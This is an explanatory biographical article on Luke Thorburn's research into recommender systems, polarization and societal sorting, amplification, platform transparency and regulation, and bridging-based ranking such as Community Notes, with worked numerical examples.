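# Luke Thorburn: career and research on recommender systems, conflict and AI governance

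## Statistics in Melbourne and doctoral research at King's College London

Luke Thorburn trained as a statistician and studies how algorithms affect human conflict, mostly as a doctoral researcher in computer science at King's College London. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Luke Thorburn*, his topics include the dangers that social media algorithms pose to society as a whole, the institutions and tools for governing AI democratically, and how algorithms could help peacemaking in places in conflict.

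Much of this work concerns recommender systems, which are algorithms that choose which items from a large pool to show a user. Thorburn's examples, given in an interview with his doctoral centre about his blog, Understanding Recommenders, include the Facebook feed and the YouTube homepage (STAI CDT, 2023). Engagement-based ranking orders items by how likely they are to draw clicks, likes, comments, shares or viewing time. A common fear is that such ranking increases affective polarization, which is emotional dislike of people on the other side, as distinct from disagreement over policy. For example, two neighbours can agree about taxes but loathe each other because they vote for different parties.

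### From Melbourne to London

Thorburn completed a BSc and then an MSc, with distinction, in statistics and stochastic processes (the mathematics of systems that change partly by chance) at the University of Melbourne. At the university's Hunt Lab for Intelligence Research, he also worked on computational argumentation, which treats arguments as structures that a computer can store and examine, and applied epistemology, the study of how people can reason and form beliefs better in practice. "Intelligence" in the lab's name refers to the work of intelligence agencies. The lab, then led by Tim van Gelder, was a research partner for organisations that wanted to improve their analysis.

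In *Optimizing Language Models for Argumentative Reasoning*, a paper from that period, Thorburn and Kruger (2022) tested whether a language model can help an analyst build an argument map, a diagram of claims and the reasons for and against them. They gave GPT Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, six tasks, such as suggesting an objection or supplying a missing premise. They tried five ways of adapting the model, from rewording the prompt to retraining all its parameters. With a few exceptions, an expert rater found 15 to 50% of its answers coherent, compared with 65 to 82% of claims that people had written on the debating site Kialo. GPT Neo was a small model even then, and the figures are now of historical interest.

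In 2021 Thorburn entered the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI CDT). King's College London leads the centre in collaboration with Imperial College London, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body, funds it. STAI CDT's *PhD programme* describes its focus as symbolic AI, which represents a system and its behaviour in an explicit language so that people can verify the system and follow its reasoning. King's calls a system safe when there is some assurance that it behaves correctly, and trusted when the average user can have confidence in it.

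Social media feeds are not an obvious subject for such a centre, since recommenders learn most of what they do from data. Thorburn said in the STAI CDT profile *Luke Thorburn* that he chose the centre because it gave him formal support and left him free to work where AI meets "epistemic systems", roughly the arrangements through which a society comes to believe things. He also valued the small cohort, and London put him near the academics, companies and civil society groups whose work interested him. His principal supervisor is Maria Polukarov and his second supervisor is Carmine Ventre, both co-authors of his formal papers. King's College London's page *Luke Thorburn* lists Aviv Ovadya, his co-author on "Bridging Systems", as third supervisor.

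His first plan was to bring content moderation and recommender systems closer to the interests of society, using tools from two branches of economic theory. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision, and Thorburn wanted to apply it to people's views on the ethical values a recommender should reflect. Combining these views can be difficult. Suppose one user ranks accuracy first, then civility, then variety. A second ranks civility first, then variety, then accuracy, and a third ranks variety first, then accuracy, then civility. Two of the three prefer accuracy to civility, two prefer civility to variety, and two prefer variety to accuracy, so the majority preferences form a cycle and no value wins.

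The other tool, mechanism design, is the study of how to design rules for people who will pursue their own ends. If users' ratings decide what a feed promotes, for example, a political campaign has a reason to rate dishonestly. A designer would look for a rating rule that leaves little to gain from lying. Thorburn intended to use these ideas to model the incentives people face when they interact with a recommender.

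### Preferences as points in a space

A system has to represent preferences before it can aggregate them, and many systems represent them geometrically. A recommender typically learns an embedding for each user and each item, which is a list of numbers giving a position in a space. It then assumes that users prefer items closer to them. In *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022), Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre asked how much error this representation introduces.

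The Euclidean model gives each person an ideal point w and each option a location x. The person prefers option a to option b exactly when a is nearer to w, that is, when ‖xᵃ − w‖ < ‖xᵇ − w‖. The circle of three rankings above cannot fit the model if the space is a line. One of the three options must lie in the middle, and the middle option can never be anybody's farthest, but in the circle each option comes last for somebody. The same three rankings do fit on a flat plane. The economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier proved a more general result in 2007: if the number of dimensions is less than both the number of people minus one and the number of options minus one, some sets of rankings will not fit.

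Thorburn and colleagues found that nearly all populations can fail to fit. In d dimensions, a circle of d + 2 options is enough to prevent a fit. Let q be the chance that a population with random rankings contains one particular circle of that size. A set of A options contains ⌊A/(d + 2)⌋ separate groups of d + 2. These groups behave independently, so the chance that the population doesn't fit is at least 1 − (1 − q)^⌊A/(d + 2)⌋. For ten people and one dimension, q is about 0.57 for a single group of three options. Thirty options make ten such groups, which raises the chance that the population doesn't fit on a line above 99.9%. The proportion of populations that don't fit falls quickly as dimensions are added.

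To measure the size of the misfit, Thorburn and colleagues imagined fitting the best possible model to a population and then drawing one more ranking at random from that population. They counted the pairs of options that the model's closest ranking orders differently from the one drawn. By their bound, the average error is in some cases at least 7% of the maximum, which means the model puts at least 7% of pairs in the wrong order on average. Random guessing would get half of them wrong.

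The derivation first sets an upper limit on how many rankings the space can hold at once, then places that many at random among all possible rankings and calculates how far a new one would be from its nearest neighbour. Regular spacing would leave smaller gaps than random placement, so the 7% is better treated as an estimate than as a strict minimum.

The error result holds only if the population contains at least as many distinct rankings as the space allows. An election can easily meet this condition. Ten candidates on a line have 45 midpoints between pairs, and a voter's ranking changes only when the voter's ideal point crosses one of them, so the line allows just 46 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. A very large recommender platform, which Thorburn and colleagues put at about a billion users and a hundred billion items, cannot meet the condition. By the same count, even a line through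 that many items allows about 5 × 10²¹ rankings, far more than there are users.

So the 7% figure does not apply to a global feed. The finding that most sets of rankings fail to fit does not depend on that condition, but it assumes that every ranking is equally likely, whereas people's tastes cluster. Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a feed may only need to get the top of each person's ranking right. They also leave open whether a neural network trained together with its embeddings learns to correct for the errors. The paper supports caution about treating distances between embeddings as an accurate record of what people want, especially when the embeddings have few dimensions.

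### Sorting and polarization

Thorburn's later formal work moves from individual preferences to patterns of preferences across a population. "Societal Sorting as a Systemic Risk of Recommenders", a paper for the 2024 RecSys conference on recommender systems, distinguishes polarization from societal sorting, which people often conflate in everyday talk. Polarization is people moving apart along one dimension, as when fewer people hold moderate opinions on immigration and more hold opinions at either extreme. Societal sorting is a rise in the statistical dependence between people's traits, so that knowing one trait makes it easier to predict the others.

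Suppose half of a population lives in cities and half in the countryside, and half votes left and half right.

| Share of the population | Independent traits | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| City, left | 25% | 45% |
| City, right | 25% | 5% |
| Countryside, left | 25% | 5% |
| Countryside, right | 25% | 45% |

Half the people still live in cities and half still vote left, so polling on each trait separately would show no change. But the correlation between the traits has risen from 0 to 0.8, so guessing someone's vote from where they live is now right nine times in ten instead of five.

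The mathematics comes from an earlier paper, *Polarization as Probabilistic Dependence*, in which Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre still counted sorting as a kind of polarization. Their complaint was that most formal measures of polarization reach zero only when everybody is the same. A platform that minimized such a measure would be working towards unanimity. They proposed instead a measure called sortedness, built on entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a trait. For two traits X and Y it is

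S = 1 − [H(X,Y) − max{H(X), H(Y)}] / [H(X) + H(Y) − max{H(X), H(Y)}],

where H(X) is the uncertainty about one trait and H(X,Y) the uncertainty about both together. Independent traits give 0. In the example each trait carries one bit of uncertainty. The pair carries two bits before sorting and about 1.47 after it, which takes S from 0 to 0.53. The definition extends to any number of traits.

Thorburn and colleagues then proved that, for traits with distinct categories, it is always possible in principle to lower sortedness to any chosen level without changing the split on any single trait, so they call the measure "orthogonal to public opinion". The companion proof for continuous traits fails as written because it sets the remaining uncertainty about a fully determined trait to zero. That is correct for categories, but for continuous variables the quantity is minus infinity.

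Thorburn and colleagues conclude from the result that a platform could reduce polarization without disadvantaging existing political groups. The theorem does not support a claim this strong. If the change shown in the table is reversed, people who are both urban and left-wing fall from 45% of the population to 25%. A party that depends on these voters would lose almost half its natural base, even though no single opinion had become less popular. Thorburn and colleagues are more cautious on other points. They do not want opinion frozen, and they do not treat complete independence as an ideal, since it would leave people with little in common with their own families and communities. They also note that the score depends on which traits a researcher includes.

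Sorting can count as a risk because it leaves fewer traits that cut across each other, and such traits give people something in common with their opponents. Thorburn and colleagues cite conflict studies that found civil war was less likely where religion, class or region cut across ethnic identity. They also cite American studies that found partisan sorting was rising and predicted how emotionally people responded to political messages. "Systemic risk" is also a legal term. As *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) sets out, the EU's Digital Services Act lists four kinds, including negative effects on democratic processes and public security. Sorting would fit most naturally there.

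The evidence linking recommenders to sorting is much weaker. One proposed mechanism is a shift from local to national news. When people take their cues locally, being religious may go with the left in one town and the right in the next, so these associations partly cancel out across the country. They become more consistent if everybody follows the same national argument. The support Thorburn and colleagues cite for this is a simulation in which more exposure to national or global news increased partisan sorting. A recommender could also increase sorting more directly, because it predicts what a user will like from what similar users liked. Someone who shares one taste with a group then sees more of what the group likes in other areas. This reasoning justifies looking for an effect but doesn't show that one exists.

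Evidence on the related question is divided. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which Cho and colleagues altered the YouTube histories of 108 undergraduates and found that the recommendations reinforced their political beliefs. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots that copied real viewing patterns and found no push towards radical videos. When the bots switched from strongly partisan to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations also became moderate after about thirty videos. Both studies focus on politics, whereas a test of sorting would have to follow several traits in the same people over time and compare those whose feeds differed.

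### When influence is wrong

Using a feed to reduce sorting means influencing people, and Thorburn had already written about when that is acceptable. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) starts from the view that influence is acceptable unless something makes it wrong, and lists reasons it might be wrong. The acronym stands for secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity. Secrecy covers both hidden aims and hidden means. A user may know that a feed is built to hold attention but not that it does so by drifting towards conspiracy theories. Influence reduces agency if, for example, it removes options, bypasses reason or is too hard to resist. Exogeneity means that the influence serves somebody else's interests over those of the person influenced, even if that person comes to no harm.

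In their privacy example, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues worried that a recommender might infer a user's political leaning from behaviour, without the user knowing, and tailor content to it. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (2026) reports a real case of such profiling on X, apparently not by design. It also explores limiting the political information in the recommender while keeping its suggestions relevant.

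SHAPE is based on an extensive but unstructured search of the literature, and it acknowledges that its categories overlap. It suggests that a design team go through the list, write down where its product raises each concern, and use the answers to make changes. For enforcement, it looks to the professional culture of journalism, the ethics boards that review research on human subjects, and advertising law. But the framework doesn't weight the concerns or set thresholds for them, and almost any personalized feed would raise several. A team deciding whether a feed designed to reduce sorting was permissible would get a good list of objections but would still have to decide which were serious enough to rule the feed out.

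## Understanding Recommenders and advice on regulating feeds

SHAPE lists questions about influence for design teams to ask. Thorburn also wrote for the regulators of such teams, who often must first learn how a feed works. The first article in the Understanding Recommenders series appeared in January 2022. His co-authors are Jonathan Stray, who works on recommender design at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Priyanjana Bengani of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism.

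A year later Thorburn told STAI CDT that they wanted to reach people in policy and civil society who may have no technical background, while keeping the technical detail accurate. They hoped the articles would remain useful as references for some years. Articles on how recommenders work, preferences, engagement, amplification and transparency came out between January and August 2022, and by January 2023 the series also covered measurement and influence. Two more articles on measurement and influence followed in April 2023, and one in June 2024 argued for experiments.

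### From millions of posts to one screen

Platforms keep most of their ranking systems secret, so *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) draws on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. It found that the big feeds share a sequence of stages.

The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a later stage to rank lower. Moderation usually happens once for all users, whereas the later stages depend on the individual user.

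Candidate generation then cuts possibly millions of items to about 500. A feed built around following can collect what a user's contacts have posted since the last visit, plus some good posts the user missed. The YouTube homepage can't do this, so it uses a smaller, less compute-intensive version of the model that does the final ranking.

For each remaining item, other models predict the chance that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. They learn from past behaviour, and their only goal is accuracy. The value model, the formula that combines these predictions into one score, decides how much each kind of behaviour counts. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

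score = a × Pr(like) + b × Pr(comment) + c × Pr(share)

Suppose a platform sets a = 1, b = 5 and c = 10, and has two posts to rank. All the numbers here are invented.

| Post | Pr(like) | Pr(comment) | Pr(share) | Score if b = 5 | Score if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| A row about parking | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The row about parking comes first when a comment is worth five likes, but the photo does when a comment is worth only two. The order changes at b = 3.125, even though the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same.

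Real formulas have more terms, some of which subtract points for signs of low quality. Suppose the platform kept b at 5 but subtracted twice the probability that a post is low-quality. If that probability were 0.1 for the parking row and zero for the photo, the parking row's score would fall to 0.45, below the photo's. Weights can also be negative, as for a click on "See Fewer Posts Like This", or vary from user to user. Some companies let an algorithm choose the weights that best keep people coming back.

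The value model scores each post separately, so the top ten posts may all be about one scandal. Re-ranking addresses this by adjusting the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalizes successive posts from the same account. The user then sees the top of the adjusted list, often with adverts that a separate recommender picks.

### What people click and what they want

The value model's predictions are mostly guesses about behaviour, and the article on preferences considered whether behaviour shows what people want. CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a short notice of the article, summarises its argument that we cannot learn what people want, or what is best for them, by watching their choices. Someone who reads forty angry replies and regrets it leaves much the same record as someone who enjoyed them.

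Thorburn later co-wrote *Better Feeds* (2025), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The report calls on platforms to use surveys and stated preferences to learn what users value over the long term.

But few people fill in surveys, and those who do may describe the person they would like to be. A viewer may ask for documentaries and then watch crime shows. If the service supplies the documentaries and the viewer cancels, it is hard to say which preference was real. The shortage of answers is easier to address. A platform can train a model on the answers it has to predict everyone else's, just as it predicts likes, and add these predictions to the value model as another term. However, people who answer surveys may differ from people who don't. Stray has since brought together representatives of eight platforms to discuss alternatives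 to ranking by engagement.

The conflict between what people say and what they do is harder to settle. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) go further and challenge the usual justification for recommenders, that satisfying preferences makes people better off. If they are right, measuring preferences better would not be enough to justify a feed. Surveys would still be worth running because they catch things that clicks miss, such as regret.

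### Amplified compared with what?

By 2022, the word "amplification" had moved from complaints about social media into bills in the US Congress and into the EU's Digital Services Act. In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) thought the word was too vague for law. They imagined a judge with full access to a platform's data deciding whether the platform had amplified a defamatory post. The judge would need to know how far the post would have spread otherwise.

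Twitter could provide a partial answer because it had kept 1% of users on a chronological feed when it introduced its algorithmic one in 2016. Researchers could divide a post's reach in the algorithmic group by its reach in the chronological group. If a post reaches 30% of users on the current feed and 20% on the chronological one, the ratio is 1.5, so the algorithm amplified it. But if last year's algorithm would have shown the post to 40% of users, the ratio against that baseline is 0.75, so the current feed suppressed it.

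Neither baseline is neutral. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often and has no defence against spam, and on Spotify or YouTube a list of every new upload would be useless. Stray and colleagues also found people using "amplified" to mean "shown" or "shown without the user asking". Banning amplification in the first sense would come close to banning the content itself. Defining it by lack of user control raises other difficulties. For example, one US bill covered algorithms that rely on "information specific to an individual", which on its face includes a list of the accounts someone follows.

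The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* argues that amplifying overtly harmful material is undesirable in absolute terms, however its reach compares with a baseline. If a feed recommends a terrorist recruitment video to a thousand people, that is still harmful even if a chronological feed would have shown it to twelve hundred. For such cases, Stray and colleagues suggest that lawmakers state the harm and the reach that triggers liability. This drops the word "amplification" and makes the restriction on speech explicit, as they wanted.

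In *Amplification and Its Discontents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the legal scholar Daphne Keller uses a working definition of amplification that covers features that increase people's exposure to content beyond what basic hosting or transmission would give it. This definition is clear enough for an essay, but a court would have to estimate how many people would find a YouTube video if YouTube recommended nothing. Keller herself was largely sceptical of laws against amplification.

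In *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani defined "relative algorithmic amplification" as the change in the distribution of a type of content under one algorithm compared with another, holding user behaviour constant. To measure this, a researcher must specify the content, the baseline and the period, and count how often people saw the content instead of how often they liked it.

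Holding behaviour constant is the difficult part, because users can take three to six months to adapt to a new feed and publishers adapt too. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers turned to sensational crime stories. The definition therefore works best over short periods. Over a year, an algorithm also has effects through the behaviour it has changed, and a measure that holds behaviour constant leaves those out.

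*From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) similarly criticises the first three terms in its title, because researchers define them in so many ways that their results are hard to combine. It proposes studying a feedback loop instead, in which what people engage with affects what the feed shows them, which affects what they think, which affects what they engage with next. The paper reports some evidence for each link, though the effects were often small. It found no study of real users that measured the whole loop consistently. Platforms directly control only the first link.

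### Published code and experiments

*A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) compares publishing a platform's algorithm, which critics often demand, with releasing documentation, data or research. It argues that releasing code alone would probably achieve little. Even if a value model gives a high weight to some kind of post, users will see few such posts if hardly anyone writes them. Published code can also help people manipulate the feed.

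Twitter released much of its code in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that privacy generally prevents the release of the trained models, and that understanding how users and the algorithm affect each other takes extensive research and experiments. Researchers made a similar complaint after the company, now X, published code again, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Published code can still reveal some things that no user survey would, such as whether a platform has boosted its owner's posts.

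*Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024) recommends experiments to regulators over other forms of transparency. If a platform shows fewer political posts to a random half of a group, and that half later reports less hostility than the other half, the feed is the likely cause. Large platforms run hundreds of experiments a week but rarely publish them. Outsiders can build imitation platforms, but people may behave differently there. They can also pay people to install a browser extension that rearranges a real feed, as Stray did for a large experiment published in 2026. However, extensions don't cover mobile apps, which by some estimates account for over 80% of use.

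The most serious objection is that forcing a US company to reorder its feed, even briefly and for research, may violate the First Amendment. Thorburn and colleagues accepted this and concluded that a direct mandate might be possible only in other countries. They thought privacy was easier to manage, through ethics review and adding noise to data. They also wanted outsiders to have some power to start experiments, because forcing companies to publish their results could discourage them from studying their own harms.

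Thorburn and colleagues noted that audits under the EU's Digital Services Act may include "experiments", although it was unclear whether these could include randomized trials. They thought the Act's data-access rules probably covered requests for the results of past experiments but not requests for new experiments.

Their earlier work on amplification suggests that a trial on a few users can also miss what would happen if the whole platform changed, because people in the trial still read and reply to everyone else. This makes experiments less reliable as forecasts, but published code gives no estimate of the effect.

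### Court briefs and Ofcom

According to Thorburn's biography at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the project was cited in three US Supreme Court cases involving Google and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the traceable citations are in a brief that outsiders filed to inform the judges. The plaintiffs sued over YouTube's alleged recommendation of ISIS videos. Section 230, a US law, stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and the case depended on whether that protection covers recommendations.

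The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a non-profit group, and six technologists told the Court that it does, because every service has to select and order what it displays. The part of their brief that makes this argument cites *How Platform Recommenders Work* and the project's article on engagement. Stray was one of the six, so the citations are not entirely independent recognition. The Court resolved the case without deciding the Section 230 question.

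The other two cases are presumably *Moody v. NetChoice* and *NetChoice v. Paxton*, which the Court decided together in July 2024. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) filed a brief in both, but the claim that the project was cited in these cases rests on the biography, which does not specify whether the citations were in briefs or opinions.

Those cases matter for the project's proposals in any event. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of other people's posts as protected expression and barred states from interfering with it to impose their own idea of balance. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to what users do. Illinois has argued that TikTok's feed is not expressive because it aims solely at engagement, and the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that the state's suit survived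 a First Amendment challenge at an early stage. If the exception covers only feeds that aim solely at engagement, it may be narrow, because no real platform optimizes for engagement alone, as the project pointed out in its first article.

According to the same biography, Thorburn has also advised Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, on regulating recommender systems. The biography does not give the date or content of the advice, so whether the advice influenced Ofcom's rules is unknown.

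### Rules that regulators had neglected

After *Moody*, Thorburn and three co-authors looked for ways to regulate platforms without dictating the balance of opinion. *Underexplored Ways to Regulate Social Media* (Lubin, Mayberry and colleagues, 2024) draws on a longer paper that maps possible rules in two ways. One map treats a platform as a set of parts, such as accounts, feeds and adverts, and the other treats it as a market in which people exchange attention, information and money.

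They found three neglected areas on the first map. Rules on account creation could require stronger proof that an account is legitimate, even if its owner stays anonymous in public, which might also reduce fraud. Rules on interfaces could address features such as autoplay. They also suggested holding recommenders to standards for their effects on outcomes like mental health, which would push companies to use more than engagement data. They wrote that no US rules on recommenders had passed outside Texas and Florida, but New York had enacted limits on "addictive" feeds for minors two months earlier.

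The market map pointed to taxes and subsidies, competition rules, and information that governments provide themselves. A tax matched to the harm a platform does would require a reliable estimate of that harm, which nobody has. Lubin and colleagues suggested taxing digital advertising instead and spending the money on local journalism and mental health services. This is easier to administer, but a company that made its feed less harmful would owe the same tax unless its advertising revenue also changed. Their competition proposals include making it easier for rival services to connect to a platform, so that people can leave without losing touch with friends.

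### *Better Feeds*

The Knight-Georgetown Institute published *Better Feeds* in March 2025. Its sixteen authors include Thorburn, Stray, Lubin and Ovadya. They rejected the choice that many bills offered between today's feeds and chronological ones, and looked for ways to keep personalization while changing what it serves. The main recommendations in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* would require platforms to:

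- publish the data and weights their recommenders use, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics by which they judge their product teams;
- offer a choice of recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term value, and honour users' stated preferences about what to show or block;
- give minors a feed designed for long-term value by default, or a non-personalized one if the platform doesn't know enough to do that;
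- run continuous "holdout" experiments of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit them to an independent audit.

In a holdout experiment, the platform exempts some users from design changes and later compares them with everyone else. Suppose each small change made over a year raises clicks, but the exempt users end the year more satisfied than the others. One-week tests of each change could miss that. But the comparison cannot detect harm that the old and new designs share.

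The report also leaves platforms much room to decide what "long-term value" means. A company could comply by choosing and publishing a measure that makes it look good. The separate rule on product teams' metrics is a useful check because it would show whether staff earned their bonuses for long-term value or for time spent on the app. For jurisdictions able to go further, the report recommends extending the long-term default to all users and requiring platforms to measure harm to at-risk groups.

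There is little evidence that legislators or regulators have used the report. PYMNTS's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) describes policymakers introducing and passing laws on feed design, but some of these came before the report, including a 2024 Minnesota law requiring platforms to disclose results from their experiments. In July 2025 the European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors advised platforms to give children's explicit choices priority over signals from their behaviour. This is close to the report's approach, but researchers had been proposing it for years, so the similarity does not show that the report influenced the guidelines. In a later commentary, the Knight-Georgetown Institute pointed to six trends in recommender design as signs that better feeds are possible.

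## Bridging systems: the work with Aviv Ovadya

*Better Feeds* asked platforms to design for long-term value but left them to decide what that was. Thorburn's work with Aviv Ovadya proposes one such value, bridging, which means increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides without requiring agreement.

Ovadya was first a software engineer and product manager, and later became the first chief technologist of the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility. As a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, he proposed bridging-based ranking, which rewards items expected to bridge divides. He set out the idea in a 2022 Belfer Center blog post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?*, and expanded it that May into a Belfer Center report, *Bridging-Based Ranking*.

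Ovadya argued that ranking by engagement creates an incentive to be divisive. Attention can bring money and power, so a feed that ranks by engagement helps determine which politicians, journalists and entertainers succeed, and divisive ones do well. He also considered chronological feeds and letting users pick their own ranking, perhaps from an outside supplier. He thought people who seek to divide would still gain under these alternatives unless the rankings favoured bridging.

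The joint paper came out as a draft in January 2023, and the Washington Post covered it that month in a story that Cape Argus (2023) also ran. The Knight First Amendment Institute later published a revised version. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) say that bridging should make room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. It doesn't mean ending conflict or moving everyone to the centre. Two neighbours could still vote differently on a plan for a new road, but each would know the other's real reasons. Often only people's beliefs about the other side need to change, because they overestimate how different their opponents are from them.

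### Allocators, relations, signals and metrics

Ovadya and Thorburn's framework starts with attention allocators, systems that help select what people attend to. A feed fills a limited number of positions with posts, and a facilitator divides limited meeting time among speakers. Their third example is an online process, often called a collective dialogue, in which many people submit statements and vote on each other's to find where they agree. They prefer "allocation" to "amplification" because it reflects the scarcity of attention and doesn't require a baseline for comparison.

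Bridging is a matter of degree. The same recommender could calm a dispute or inflame it, depending on one weight in its value model.

To detect whether an item crosses a divide, a system needs a relation model, which represents people, items and how people respond to those items. The model can be a graph, such as a network of who follows whom, or a space in which people with similar views sit close together. Polis, an open-source tool for collective dialogues that Taiwan has used in making digital policy, records each vote as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It then compresses the votes into two dimensions and sorts participants into two to five clusters. Such a map can lose some of the variety in people's views, as Thorburn's work on Euclidean preferences suggested. It also doesn't show by itself whether a gap matters, since librarians and anglers, for example, may form separate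 clusters without any hostility between them.

Signals are the numbers a system uses to rank individual items. They can come from patterns of interaction, from the content itself (a classifier might detect contempt) or from surveys. In one common survey question, the feeling thermometer, people rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100.

Metrics are used to evaluate the whole system. A relation metric describes a population at one moment, and a bridging metric describes how the relation metric changes over time. For example, if the relation metric is the average gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party, and it falls from 40 points to 38, the bridging metric is −2. It would still take an experiment to show that the feed caused the change.

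Ovadya and Thorburn recommend using several metrics because a single one can mislead. They cite a Stanford project in which one intervention reduced hostility between parties but increased support for partisan violence, so a platform that measured only hostility would have considered it a success.

### Three patterns that might indicate bridging

The paper compares three patterns of interaction, which it calls motifs. Diverse approval is approval of an item by people who usually disagree. With response bimodality, items are preferred when their ratings don't cluster at the two extremes. With exposure diversity, bridging means that people see items from sources they don't normally encounter.

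Suppose two groups of 100 people rate two posts.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the first group | 90 | 45 |
| Approvals in the second group | 10 | 45 |
| Total approvals | 100 | 90 |
| Approval in the less approving group | 10% | 45% |

A ranks first by total approval, but B ranks first if each item is scored by its approval in the group that likes it less, which is a simple way to apply diverse approval. The drawback is that fewer people like B, and it doesn't have majority approval in either group.

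If people could only approve or disapprove, response bimodality would barely distinguish post A, which divides the 200 people 100 to 100, from post B, which divides them 90 to 110. Response bimodality depends on the spread of the ratings and does not depend on who gave them, so it does not show that the split over A follows the line between the groups.

Exposure diversity could mean showing A to more of the second group, where 90 out of 100 people don't approve of it. Ovadya and Thorburn doubt this motif because several studies had failed to find the algorithmic filter bubbles it is meant to counter, and because an experiment by the sociologist Chris Bail and colleagues suggested that seeing opposing views can increase polarization. They consider diverse approval more promising but say that the evidence for all three motifs was limited.

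Diverse approval is also linked to Thorburn's years in Melbourne. Tim van Gelder, who led the lab where Thorburn worked, had worked on YourView, an Australian site for debating policy before the 2013 election. Participants earned credibility mainly when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments.

### How Community Notes estimates agreement

The best-known use of diverse approval is Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Nobody tells the system which side a rater is on. It infers this from the pattern of ratings, using a model that predicts each one as

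predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the global mean, bᵤ is higher for raters who rate every note generously, and bₙ is the note term. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term therefore measures approval that shared viewpoint does not explain, and X shows a note publicly only if this term is high enough.

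Suppose posts A and B are notes, the two groups have viewpoint factors of +1 and −1, μ is 0.3, and no rater is unusually generous. Note A's average ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 fit a note term of 0.2 and a viewpoint factor of 0.4, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1. Note B's average ratings of 0.45 and 0.45 fit a note term of 0.15 and a viewpoint factor of zero.

If 180 of 200 raters came from the first group, A's raw average would rise to 0.82 while B's stayed at 0.45. The note terms would stay the same, so a group can't push its favourite notes through by turning up in larger numbers. (The real model also penalizes large terms, and note terms most heavily, so that it explains ratings by viewpoint where it can.)

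But A's note term is still slightly higher than B's. The method finds the approval expected from a rater in the middle, which is less strict than ranking by the less approving group. How strict it is depends heavily on the cut-off. If a note needed a term of 0.4, its average across the two groups would have to reach 0.7. Even a note that everyone in the first group called helpful would then need an average rating of 0.4 from the second.

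### Objections and the replies to them

Ovadya and Thorburn discuss the objections to bridging at length and concede a good deal. Many people would say that some divides should be left alone because one side is abhorrent or has no respect for human rights. Ovadya and Thorburn answer that the people affected should decide where bridging is appropriate, for example through citizens' assemblies. But a majority in an assembly could still vote to bridge a divide that a persecuted minority had good reason to keep.

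Others argue that conflict drives social change. Clyde (2022) made this kind of argument against Ovadya's first proposal in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, warning that bridging could interfere with how a democracy works out its way forward. The reply is that bridging aims to make conflict productive, not to remove it. But it can take years to find out which conflicts were productive. A civil rights march may offend much of the public at the time, and a signal based on that week's approval would count against posts supporting it.

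A shared prejudice can also unite opponents. If 60 people in each group approved of a post insulting a small minority, it would outrank B. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that a system may need extra constraints to prevent this. A better relation model could also help. If the minority counted as a third group, its disapproval would push the post down the ranking, though someone would still have to decide which minorities to count.

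Bland content may win too. A cat video liked by 95 people in each group beats both A and B. The paper suggests combining diverse approval with signals that favour deeper content, but says a bridging feed might still end up promoting mostly cat videos.

Bridging may also reduce engagement on platforms. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that it could lower moderation costs and keep users for longer, though it might slow growth at first. They expect bridging to be hardest to maintain where platforms compete for attention and easiest under a monopoly. This expectation is in tension with the competition rules Thorburn and Lubin later proposed.

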